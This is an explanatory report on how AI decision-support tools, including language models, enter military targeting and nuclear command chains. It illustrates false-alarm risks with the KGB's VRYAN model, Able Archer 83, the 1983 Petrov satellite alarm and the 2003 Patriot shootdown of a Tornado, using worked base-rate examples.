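# Dual-use AI models in military and nuclear decisions

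## How AI models come to influence weapons decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, summarise intelligence reports, pick out possible targets and draft plans of attack. Defence contractors build some of this software solely for war. Other software comes from the commercial market and uses dual-use models, which are AI models made for general civilian use that also have military uses. The best known are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write and reason, and can carry out tasks when connected to other software. Millions of people use one such model, ChatGPT, for homework and office correspondence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) lists ChatGPT and Claude Gov, a government version of Anthropic's model Claude, among the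 models that US government agencies had approved for experiments and pilot projects.

Such models usually influence weapons decisions through decision support, which is software that gives assessments or options to the person who decides. A navigation app does this for a driver. A military equivalent might estimate how many civilians a particular bomb would put at risk at a particular address, and an officer would then decide whether to drop it.

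Older decision support follows rules that a programmer wrote. A tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer from the same inputs, and anyone can check the formula. Machine learning software derives its own rules from examples, so it can handle problems that nobody could write rules for, but its users may not know why it produced a given answer. This contrast is central to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

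### From sensor to strike

Militaries organise the work differently, but the path to a strike usually has five steps: sensors detect something, analysts assess what it is, planners draw up options, a commander decides, and forces execute the order. In the first step, for example, a drone might film a truck driving away from the scene of a recent attack.

A vision model can scan footage and mark a truck, so an analyst doesn't have to watch hours of empty road. It can also miss the truck or mislabel it. Some errors begin earlier, in the measurements. Early in the Iraq War, according to the ICRC study, US forces often located targets with satellite coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres.

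Assessment is harder, because a camera can measure a truck's size and speed but not its driver's intentions. Any software that rates hostility has to rely on assumptions about how sensor measurements relate to intent. The ICRC study describes a system that rates a vehicle as more likely to be hostile if its driving departs from a "normal" pattern, if it comes from a particular area and if it appears soon after enemy action nearby. A farmer fleeing the fighting could meet all three conditions. A language model might then include the rating in a daily intelligence summary, where the next reader would see the words "hostile vehicle" without seeing the blurred image used to make the rating.

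Planners now need a weapon, a position to fire from and a time. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, notes that militaries often use AI to identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. In one experiment that the ICRC study cites, a planning tool cut the time needed to develop courses of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes, though this figure doesn't show whether the plans were any better. If the label on the truck is wrong, every option is based on that mistake, and the software may carefully compare artillery with an air strike when the right decision is not to attack.

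The commander sees the end product. In its comments on the study, the ICRC gives the hypothetical example of an output that reports 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. Such a score reflects how closely the case resembles patterns in earlier data, so it is an imperfect guide to whether the vehicle is a tank. It does not indicate whether firing on the vehicle would be lawful.

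Most militaries respond to such concerns by pointing to a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system can carry it out. In the example, the artillery does not fire until the commander says yes. How much protection this gives depends on what the commander can find out. When one system merges detection, assessment and planning, the person's role may shrink to accepting or rejecting a finished plan, according to the ICRC study. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, makes this worse. For example, an officer who has seen forty correct identifications may approve the forty-first despite a radio report that places the enemy elsewhere. The opposite failure also occurs when operators who distrust a system entirely ignore a correct warning.

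Policymakers have paid less attention to AI that informs weapons decisions than to weapons that fire by themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

Errors can also enter during the strike itself. In 2015 a US aircraft struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US personnel had misidentified as a Taliban compound. Operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, and the ICRC study lists that omission as one of the causes. After a strike, analysts record what they think happened. If they wrongly log a truck as a destroyed enemy vehicle, the entry may become training data for the next model. Engineers call a mistake that spreads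 through a process this way a cascading error.

### The nuclear chain

The equivalent chain for nuclear weapons is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In the United States, it includes early-warning radars, infrared satellites and aircraft that relay the president's orders to submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems.

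*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how a warning would move through the nuclear command system. Sensors report a launch. Decision-support software calculates the missile's path, likely point of impact and time remaining, and checks the track against intelligence databases. Targeting staff use the results to revise the list of possible responses. AI could help at each stage by separating warheads from decoys, suggesting courses of action and reordering targets as new information arrives.

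The American system guards against false alarms by requiring at least two independent kinds of sensor to detect a missile before an alert, such as a satellite that registers the heat of a launch and a radar that tracks the missile in flight. A fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. This protection depends on the independence of the two sources, so it does not guard against errors introduced by a model that merges both feeds into a single assessment, or by an intelligence summary that has already led officers to expect an attack.

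Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe how an error might get past safeguards. In their example, a model hallucinates, meaning that it generates false information with apparent confidence, and produces data about a threat that does not exist. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they fail, human operators may compare the data with the original source. If the operators also fail, the false data lead to strike recommendations. The risk from the hallucination is the probability that every safeguard fails.

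Keeping a person in the loop helps much more if that person judges warnings independently of the automatic systems. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the automatic systems miss 1 false warning in 100. If operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, 1 in 10,000 gets through. If operators tend to trust whatever the automatic systems have let pass, and so miss half, 1 in 200 gets through.

Such an error could affect strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for arms. Two rivals are in a fairly stable position when each is confident in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, because neither then gains by striking first. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example of this capability, and Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably would weaken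 that confidence and make a pre-emptive strike more tempting.

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. A Pakistani adviser said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

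An AI model can affect a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, while Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun. Shanahan was more concerned about neighbouring systems: conventional sensors, intelligence tools and language models that staff use for routine analysis. Their outputs feed assessments that eventually reach a president or prime minister, who may not know that AI contributed to them.

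### Wrong assumptions and distorted data

Two hazards deserve separate treatment, because they enter a system at different points and call for different remedies.

One source of error is the threat model, a system's set of assumptions about what an adversary may do, why, and what signs would come first. A threat model is mis-specified when its assumptions don't match the situation in which people use it, even if the designers wrote them in deliberately. A battle simulation might include a rule that the enemy will prefer tactics that keep its own soldiers safe. If the enemy is willing to take heavy losses, the simulation will give poor forecasts, however good its maps and troop counts are. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the same kind of risk on a far larger scale with its computer model of the likelihood of an American attack.

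The other hazard comes from conflict data, the records of wars, crises, surveillance or strikes that developers use to build or train a system. A system can learn a false assumption about the enemy from these records even if nobody has written it down. Armies collect most data where they have sensors, and adversaries work to deceive those sensors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists both problems among the reasons military data are skewed. If most of the armed men in a set of training images are fighters, a model may learn to treat a rifle as proof that a man is a fighter, and so mistake an armed policeman for one.

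There may also be too little data. States have used nuclear weapons in conflict only twice, and Shanahan notes that leaders have seriously considered using them in relatively few crises. On nuclear questions, a language model therefore has to draw largely on war games, simulations and decades of deterrence theory, which record how people imagined a nuclear crisis would go.

In principle, reviewers can find a designer's assumption in the code or the manual and check whether it is true, but they have to infer a learned assumption from the model's behaviour because it is spread across the model's internal numbers. Real systems can contain both kinds of assumption. For example, engineers who decide that every vehicle must be either "threat" or "no threat" make an assumption before training starts, and the data then determine where the line between the two labels falls.

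More computing power alone does not correct wrong assumptions or skewed data. Suppose the designers have assumed that an enemy who moves missiles out of their garrisons is preparing to attack, when the enemy actually moves them because it fears being attacked. A faster computer will count more missiles sooner, but its output will still wrongly indicate an attack, with more evidence appearing to support it. If the data are skewed, a larger model may fit the skew more closely.

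High accuracy on test data is less reassuring than it seems, because developers usually draw the test cases from the same records as the training cases or label them under the same assumptions. The score then measures agreement with those records. The ICRC study cites a US Air Force targeting system whose supposed success rate was 90 percent but whose true rate was closer to 25 percent. It uses the case to show that even subtle differences in how data are gathered can cause failures. In war, adversaries tend to create such differences deliberately, because once they learn what a system looks for, they stop doing it.

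Accuracy helps a great deal with some tasks. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A missile in flight follows known equations, so better sensors and software will track it more accurately. Analysts have no accurate models or direct observations for predicting an enemy commander's next move, so some uncertainty will remain however good the software is. Many of the problems arise when one display presents both kinds of prediction in the same format.

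### The dispute over decision support

Supporters of these tools argue that people cannot process all the relevant information unaided. An air-defence crew cannot watch the whole sky by eye, and no staff can read every report that bears on a target. Yet the law of war requires commanders to base their decisions on information from all available sources. The ICRC, which does not advocate military AI, accepts in a submission to the United Nations that well-designed decision support may help to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. People also make mistakes when they are tired or frightened. Shanahan is equally wary of officers who dismiss a machine in favour of gut instinct and officers who defer to it.

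Missing a real attack is also a danger. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American policy group that worked with Britain's Alan Turing Institute, is interested in AI for strategic warning because surprise can cause deaths and financial losses. Su and colleagues acknowledge that earlier detection could give leaders more time to respond. The NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, goes further in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper rates AI for nuclear communications and decision support as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, and gives its strongest warning about automated retaliation. It dates from August 2021, before language models came into wide use, so its reassurance applies best to narrower tools.

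Critics reply that the errors are hard to see. A commander can question an analyst about a doubtful report, but a model may give no explanation of its reasoning, or a misleading one. CSET warns that language models can state false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. According to another CSET report, leaders who turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary take on a new uncertainty about whether the AI has failed.

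The two sides disagree most sharply about time. If software cuts an analysis from ten minutes to one, a commander could spend the nine minutes saved checking it or fire nine minutes sooner, and military competition encourages firing sooner. The ICRC study lists faster decisions as a leading reason armed forces want these systems, and the organisation observes that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Whether decision support gives people more time therefore depends largely on the orders and habits of the force that adopts it, and on what its rivals are doing. Su and colleagues think the 2025 missile strike gives Pakistan a significant incentive to add more AI to its nuclear-related response. An officer with 45 seconds to respond would welcome a faster classification of the incoming missile, but would have almost no chance to check it.

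## The KGB computer model that measured the risk of an American attack

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s also feared having too little time. The United States was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles' actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. The KGB had spent years working on a way to detect danger long before any launch. It used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength, and a wide gap counted as a warning.

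Much of what is known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990). The board, which advises the US president on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. Its secret report was later released with many passages blacked out.

### One number for the balance of power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the board, military and economic specialists built it around a database of about 40,000 weighted elements and a program that kept recalculating the total. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the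 Soviet Union, that it could not assess the balance between the superpowers without such a tool.

The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The experts thought a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike and 70 would leave a comfortable margin. They treated 40 as a critical threshold. The Politburo received monthly reports. Some KGB officers had expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had dropped to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a statement, whose source the censors removed, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40.

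The model's threat model was that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, and a low score was a warning only under that assumption. An analyst who thought that fear of retaliation would hold American leaders back could have looked at the same score of 45 and concluded only that the Soviet Union was falling behind. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders after Stalin saw America's political and social system as the best guarantee against an unprovoked strike, until some of them changed their minds in the early 1980s.

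The German invasion of June 1941 was an obvious source of Soviet fear of surprise attack. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, describes how Stalin received many detailed warnings but chose the reassuring interpretation that Hitler would not attack without an ultimatum or while still fighting in the west. Fischer suggests that Stalin's successors may have decided it was safer to assume the worst. His argument is about the KGB's spying programme and applies less directly to the computer model. The board reports that the KGB based the model's elements on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It also connects the widespread Soviet belief that America would strike first with a deep-seated fear of foreign invasion. If the designers had started from the years 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and did not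 attack the Soviet Union, they might have chosen a different premise.

The use of wartime factors caused a further problem. It was an early case of what developers now do when they train software on records of recent wars. Industry and manpower matter a great deal in a four-year war, but in a nuclear exchange they matter much less than the number of weapons that survive the first strike. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could still have delivered about 1,500 nuclear warheads, though this was only about a quarter of the 6,100 it needed to meet its military objectives. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff and one of the most pessimistic men in Moscow, wrote in September 1983 that the defending side would always keep enough weapons to do unacceptable damage. A score of 39 would therefore not have meant that the country had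 lost its second-strike capability.

### A toy version of the index

A hypothetical index with three elements shows how such a model can raise a false alarm. Each element has a Soviet score, measured against an American score of 100, and the index is the weighted sum of the Soviet scores.

| Element | Weight | Score at first | Contribution | Score later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 0.3 | 80 | 24 | 80 | 24 |
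| Economy | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Political | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| **Index** | | | **47** | | **39.5** |

If bad harvests and a slump cut the economic score from 30 to 15, the index would fall from 47 to 39.5, just below the critical threshold. The KGB would then have to warn the leadership, even if the United States had not moved a missile or called up a reservist. The economic score would fall just as far if the Soviet economy stood still while the American one doubled, so a long boom in American house-building and car sales would also raise the measured risk of an attack.

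The index depends on the weights as much as on the data. If the designers swap the first two weights, so that military strength counts for 0.5 and the economy for 0.3, the index starts at 57 and the same slump lowers it only to 52.5, so it causes no alarm. Nobody could have checked the weights or the threshold of 40 against past cases, because there had never been a nuclear war between superpowers.

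### RYAN and its catalogue of warning signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would work together to detect it through a programme called RYAN. The board calls both the programme and the computer model VRYAN, which has an extra letter for the Russian word for "surprise". But the model compared the strength of two countries, while RYAN sent people to look for preparations for war.

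The model may have helped to create the mood in which RYAN began. According to Fischer, the KGB used a computer program several years old in early 1981 to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded in effect that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. He also points to a more immediate cause, the American aircraft that from February 1981 flew towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turned away at the last moment to keep Moscow guessing. These flights were real, although Soviet officers were wrong about what the United States planned to do.

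The clearest guide to RYAN's scope is the KGB's 1984 catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, which covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, put the number of indicators at 292. Some are sensible, such as the movement of nuclear bombs from storage to aircraft that are not normally on alert. Others are much weaker, such as a crowded car park at the White House, officials leaving a dinner early, the closure of large museums, a campaign for blood donors, or the mass slaughter of livestock to stockpile meat. Jones, who has read the full catalogue, thinks it makes the programme look more rational than earlier accounts did. For example, Soviet watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear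 war.

A sign is useful only if it appears much more often before an attack than at other times. A full White House car park and a call for blood donors are weak signs, because budget talks also fill the car park and hospitals always need blood. Military exercises are harder to judge, because armed forces use them to practise what they would do in war. Some entries in the KGB catalogue treat large exercises as a sign of attack, or as a pretext for keeping troops at high readiness. Others treat them as an innocent explanation. For example, unusual activity at NATO headquarters counts only when it is unrelated to a large staff exercise. The catalogue also lists the end of scheduled exercises at American missile test sites, so an officer could report both the start and the end of exercises as warning signs.

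The KGB knew that the list was a problem. In August 1984 Major General Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of its foreign intelligence arm, discussed it with East German colleagues, and their spy chief recorded the talks in Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. Shapkin warned against being deceived by the large number of Western measures and the indicators that hinted at them. A long list would bring false alarms, and he wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid giving. But a short list might miss an attack. About a third of Western nuclear forces stood at high readiness all the time, so a real attack might produce few of the listed signs.

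By then the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them in a new division that was to monitor the indicators day and night. Shapkin also wanted technology that could send and evaluate reports in real time. That technology was still only planned in 1984, while the VRYAN model had been producing scores for years, which is another reason not to confuse the two.

### How Moscow got the reports it asked for

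None of the officers in the KGB's London office who wrote political reports for RYAN believed that an attack was close, according to the board, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still supplied the indicators that Moscow demanded. From February 1983, Moscow required a report every two weeks, whether or not there was any news.

In March 1984 the KGB's London office sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. Its staff had found the story in a British newspaper. They also reported a local appeal for blood donors because it matched an indicator, and headquarters praised this item as especially interesting. Headquarters had earlier told the office to watch the price of donated blood, expecting it to rise before a war, but Fischer points out that British donors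 are not paid.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, described a vicious circle in which headquarters asked for alarming information, officers supplied it whether or not they believed it, and headquarters became alarmed and asked for more. The reports often arrived without a source or any context, so a reader in Moscow could not tell whether they came from a secret document or a newspaper cutting. Ten such reports from ten cities would have looked like ten separate pieces of evidence, but because a single instruction from Moscow had produced them all, their agreement would have given little protection against a false alarm.

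The board adds that even trivial items entered "the data base". It does not make clear whether this means the model's 40,000 elements or the files of the spying programme. If it means the model, worried leaders could have lowered the score that was worrying them, but the evidence does not show that they did.

### How much the model mattered

The board could not establish how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. It found no evidence that the Soviet military had tied the model to its operational plans, or that the Politburo had drawn up contingency plans based on the scores. The report's summary describes a program that would warn when a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified, but the body of the report supports a weaker claim. A score of 39 might have led only to a grim briefing.

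The board still had reasons to take the model seriously. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a scientific-looking number would appeal to them. Soviet military writings also held that the side that launched its nuclear weapons first would have an overwhelming advantage. A false warning of attack would have given leaders who believed this a reason to strike first. According to a 1988 US intelligence estimate, the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. All of this is inference, because the Americans could not hear the Soviets' discussions.

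The sources are also incomplete. The board had descriptions of the model but not its individual elements. The most important information reached Washington only in 1987, and readers of the released text cannot judge the informants because censors have removed their names. Gordievsky also described a large computer model that assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but Schaefer and colleagues report that he placed it in the Defence Ministry. There may have been two models, or one of the accounts may be wrong about who owned the model. There is good evidence that the Soviet state tried to compute the balance of power, but much weaker evidence for the exact thresholds and for what was to happen below 40.

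### The dispute over Able Archer 83

NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after a Soviet satellite gave a false warning of American missiles. NATO staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons every year, but the 1983 exercise used new procedures and took imaginary forces through successive stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

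The board describes the Soviet reaction as unprecedented. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet military suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. American commanders did not learn the full extent of the reaction until long afterwards. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, did learn of the air alert, but advised against raising American readiness in response. The board considered his advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him what the alert might mean.

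US intelligence agencies played down the war scare in two estimates, in May and August 1984. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that the talk of war was propaganda, meant to turn Western opinion against the new missiles and President Reagan. The analysts reasoned that a government expecting a nuclear attack would have prepared all its forces, but Moscow had alerted only selected air units. They thought military or political purposes were enough to explain each of the other unusual Soviet actions.

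The board objected most to the analysts' certainty. The analysts admitted that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions and had not examined in detail how Moscow might have seen recent NATO exercises, yet they wrote that they were confident. They assumed that Soviet units on which they had no information had not raised their readiness, and they explained away awkward facts one at a time. The May estimate conceded that the fear might be real, but only deep in its text. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, doubted that the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. The board called this habit mirror-imaging, the assumption that adversaries think as we do. Some Americans assumed that the KGB knew, as they did, that no attack was planned, when in fact the KGB had attributed Hitler's intentions to them.

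Later research has given the sceptics new arguments. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, the historian Simon Miles, whose article is called "The War Scare That Wasn't", argues that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise did. If he is right, the exercise did not cause the alert. Fischer accepts that Soviet fears were genuine but doubts that November 1983 was comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. He cites an American expert who questioned senior Soviet political and military officials and found none who had heard of Able Archer. Dobrynin takes the fear of war seriously in his memoirs but does not mention Able Archer.

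Those who take the danger more seriously cite the board's dates, which conflict with Miles's. The board has Soviet preparations starting on 20 October and the alert ending by 11 November, but censors have cut so much of this passage that outsiders cannot check it. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the exercise would have set off several indicators in the KGB's catalogue, including changes in communications and the issue of protective gear. However, the catalogue dates from after the exercise, and the RYAN report for November 1983 has not been found. The board explains the lack of a general mobilisation by suggesting that a frightened government might prepare quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because either a small or a large alert would count as a sign of fear.

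Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, later concluded that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf", meaning that their fear was real. Secret orders to KGB offices, expensive military measures and the files of an allied service are good evidence of that fear. The evidence that the exercise nearly led to war is much weaker. In the case of VRYAN, the fear matters more, because a government that wrongly expects an attack may act on that belief in a later crisis, even if it did not do so in November 1983.

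### Weighing rival explanations

The board thought the agencies should have set out each major explanation in full and given it one weight for the probability that it was correct and another for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. For the war scare, the board suggested three explanations: Soviet leaders were spreading propaganda to slow the American military build-up, they were exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and economic failure at home, or they really believed that America might be preparing a first strike.

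Invented numbers show why the second weight matters. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the probabilities at 60, 25 and 15 percent. Wrongly rejecting either of the first two explanations might do 5 units of harm, since the United States would merely have taken a bluff too seriously. Wrongly rejecting the third might do 100, because American commanders could then hold provocative exercises in front of a frightened nuclear power. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives 3, 1.25 and 15. The least likely explanation therefore deserves the most attention, and it would have taken little effort to act on, for instance by telling officers such as Perroots what a Soviet alert might mean.

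The method can't identify the right explanation unless analysts have already thought of it, and both sets of numbers are guesses. The board asked only for rough odds, such as "two to one", and wanted analysts to resist pressure for a single answer when the information could not support one.

The KGB could have used the same method, counting the harm from a false alarm as well as the enormous harm from missing a nuclear attack, which seems to justify RYAN even if an attack was unlikely. Suppose the KGB had put the chance of a planned American attack at 2 percent and the harm from wrongly dismissing it at 100. The chance that no attack was planned would then be 98 percent, and if wrongly rejecting that explanation led the Soviet Union to strike first, the harm would also be 100. Multiplying each chance by its harm gives 2 for wrongly dismissing an attack and 98 for wrongly striking first. If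 the only response to a warning was to send more officers to count cars outside the White House, a false alarm would do very little harm. The same evidence could therefore justify closer watching but fall far short of justifying a launch.

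## False alarms and wrong classifications in 1983 and 2003

The false satellite warning six weeks before Able Archer 83 left much less time to weigh explanations. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, falsely showed one missile, then four more, launched from the United States toward the Soviet Union. Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, the computers of US Patriot air-defence batteries also showed missiles that did not exist. This time the batteries fired, shooting down two allied aircraft and killing the three men aboard.

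### The Oko alarm

The Soviet computers analysed data from Oko, a network of early-warning satellites designed to detect the heat of American missile launches. The satellites followed Molniya orbits, long ovals that carried them high above the northern hemisphere. That night the satellites, the sun and some high clouds came into a rare alignment. Sunlight reflected off the clouds into the sensors, and the software classified it as rocket flames.

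The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had trained as an engineer. He could not launch anything himself, but he was responsible for warning his superiors of an attack. He judged the first report to be a computer error and took the same view when the system reported five missiles, although he had no direct way to confirm it. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, because it would have to destroy Soviet missiles before they could be launched. Five missiles would have left nearly all the Soviet missiles intact. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had picked up nothing after several minutes.

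The lack of radar confirmation was at first weak evidence of a false alarm, because Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. It became useful evidence only as time passed and no missiles appeared. Engineers later corrected the fault by checking Oko's readings against a satellite in geostationary orbit, which views the Earth from a different position and is unlikely to pick up the same reflection.

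Petrov's belief that an attack would be massive was itself a threat model, and he could not check it that night. It helped because the software's mistake happened to contradict it. If the clouds had produced 500 false launches, the belief would have given him reason to trust the alarm. It would also have led him to dismiss a real attack if American planners had intended to start a war with a handful of missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

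Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, thought this false alarm was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Whether he was right depends on how the officers and political leaders above Petrov would have reacted, which nobody knows. They could also have doubted the warning, but they were certainly nervous. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, and the KGB's RYAN programme was in its third year.

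### How likely a warning is to be true

Even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. How often the event happens overall is called the base rate. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance on any given day, and the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear attack.

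Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one would expect a single attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 101 would be real. In symbols:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

When an alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is therefore about 1 percent. People can easily guess 99 percent if they confuse the chance of an alarm during an attack with the chance of an attack during an alarm. Detecting every attack would barely change the 1 percent figure, but cutting false alarms to 1 day in 10,000 would raise it to about 9 percent.

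An independent second sensor helps far more. If it has the same error rates, both sensors will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. When both report an attack, there is about a 91 percent chance that it is real. However, requiring both to report an attack means missing about 2 percent of attacks, because each sensor misses 1 percent.

The gain disappears quickly if the same fault can fool both sensors:

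| Source of the alarm | False alarms in 100,000 days | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | 1.1 | 47% |
| Two sensors that share half of their false alarms | 50 | 2% |

Two satellites that looked at the same clouds from nearly the same angle would belong near the bottom of this table. Their operators would see two confirmations and might feel much safer than they were.

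Petrov expected any real attack to be massive, and this expectation worked rather like an independent sensor. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms were usually small, his estimate of the chance that the attack was real should have dropped from 1 percent to about 1 in 10,000. But an officer who shared the KGB's fears and, before the alarm, put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000 would have given the same alarm a 50 percent chance of being real.

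### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control computer and missile launchers. In Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crew could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

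The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, including some that Iraq was not known to have. The criteria were therefore very broad, and a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

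The other safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery sent a Mode 4 query and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew could have followed a procedure for flying without IFF if they had known about the fault.

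The battery could not query Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes, which the inquiry counted as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either, and the two modes would have been another pair of sensors that failed for the same reason.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The Ministry of Defence reports that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably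 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules, which suggests that the rules themselves were flawed.

Silence from an IFF set is good evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. It also reported that in 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. These figures give an approximate base rate of more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If IFF had failed on only 1 flight in 1,000, there would have been 41 silent friendly flights and nine missiles,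 so more than four in five silent objects would have been friendly. Patriot had to rely on its flight-profile criteria to tell these aircraft from missiles, so the breadth of those criteria mattered a great deal.

The automation worked well against ballistic missiles, the threat it was designed for. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A largely automatic protocol makes sense when missiles arrive in large numbers, faster than people can handle them, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

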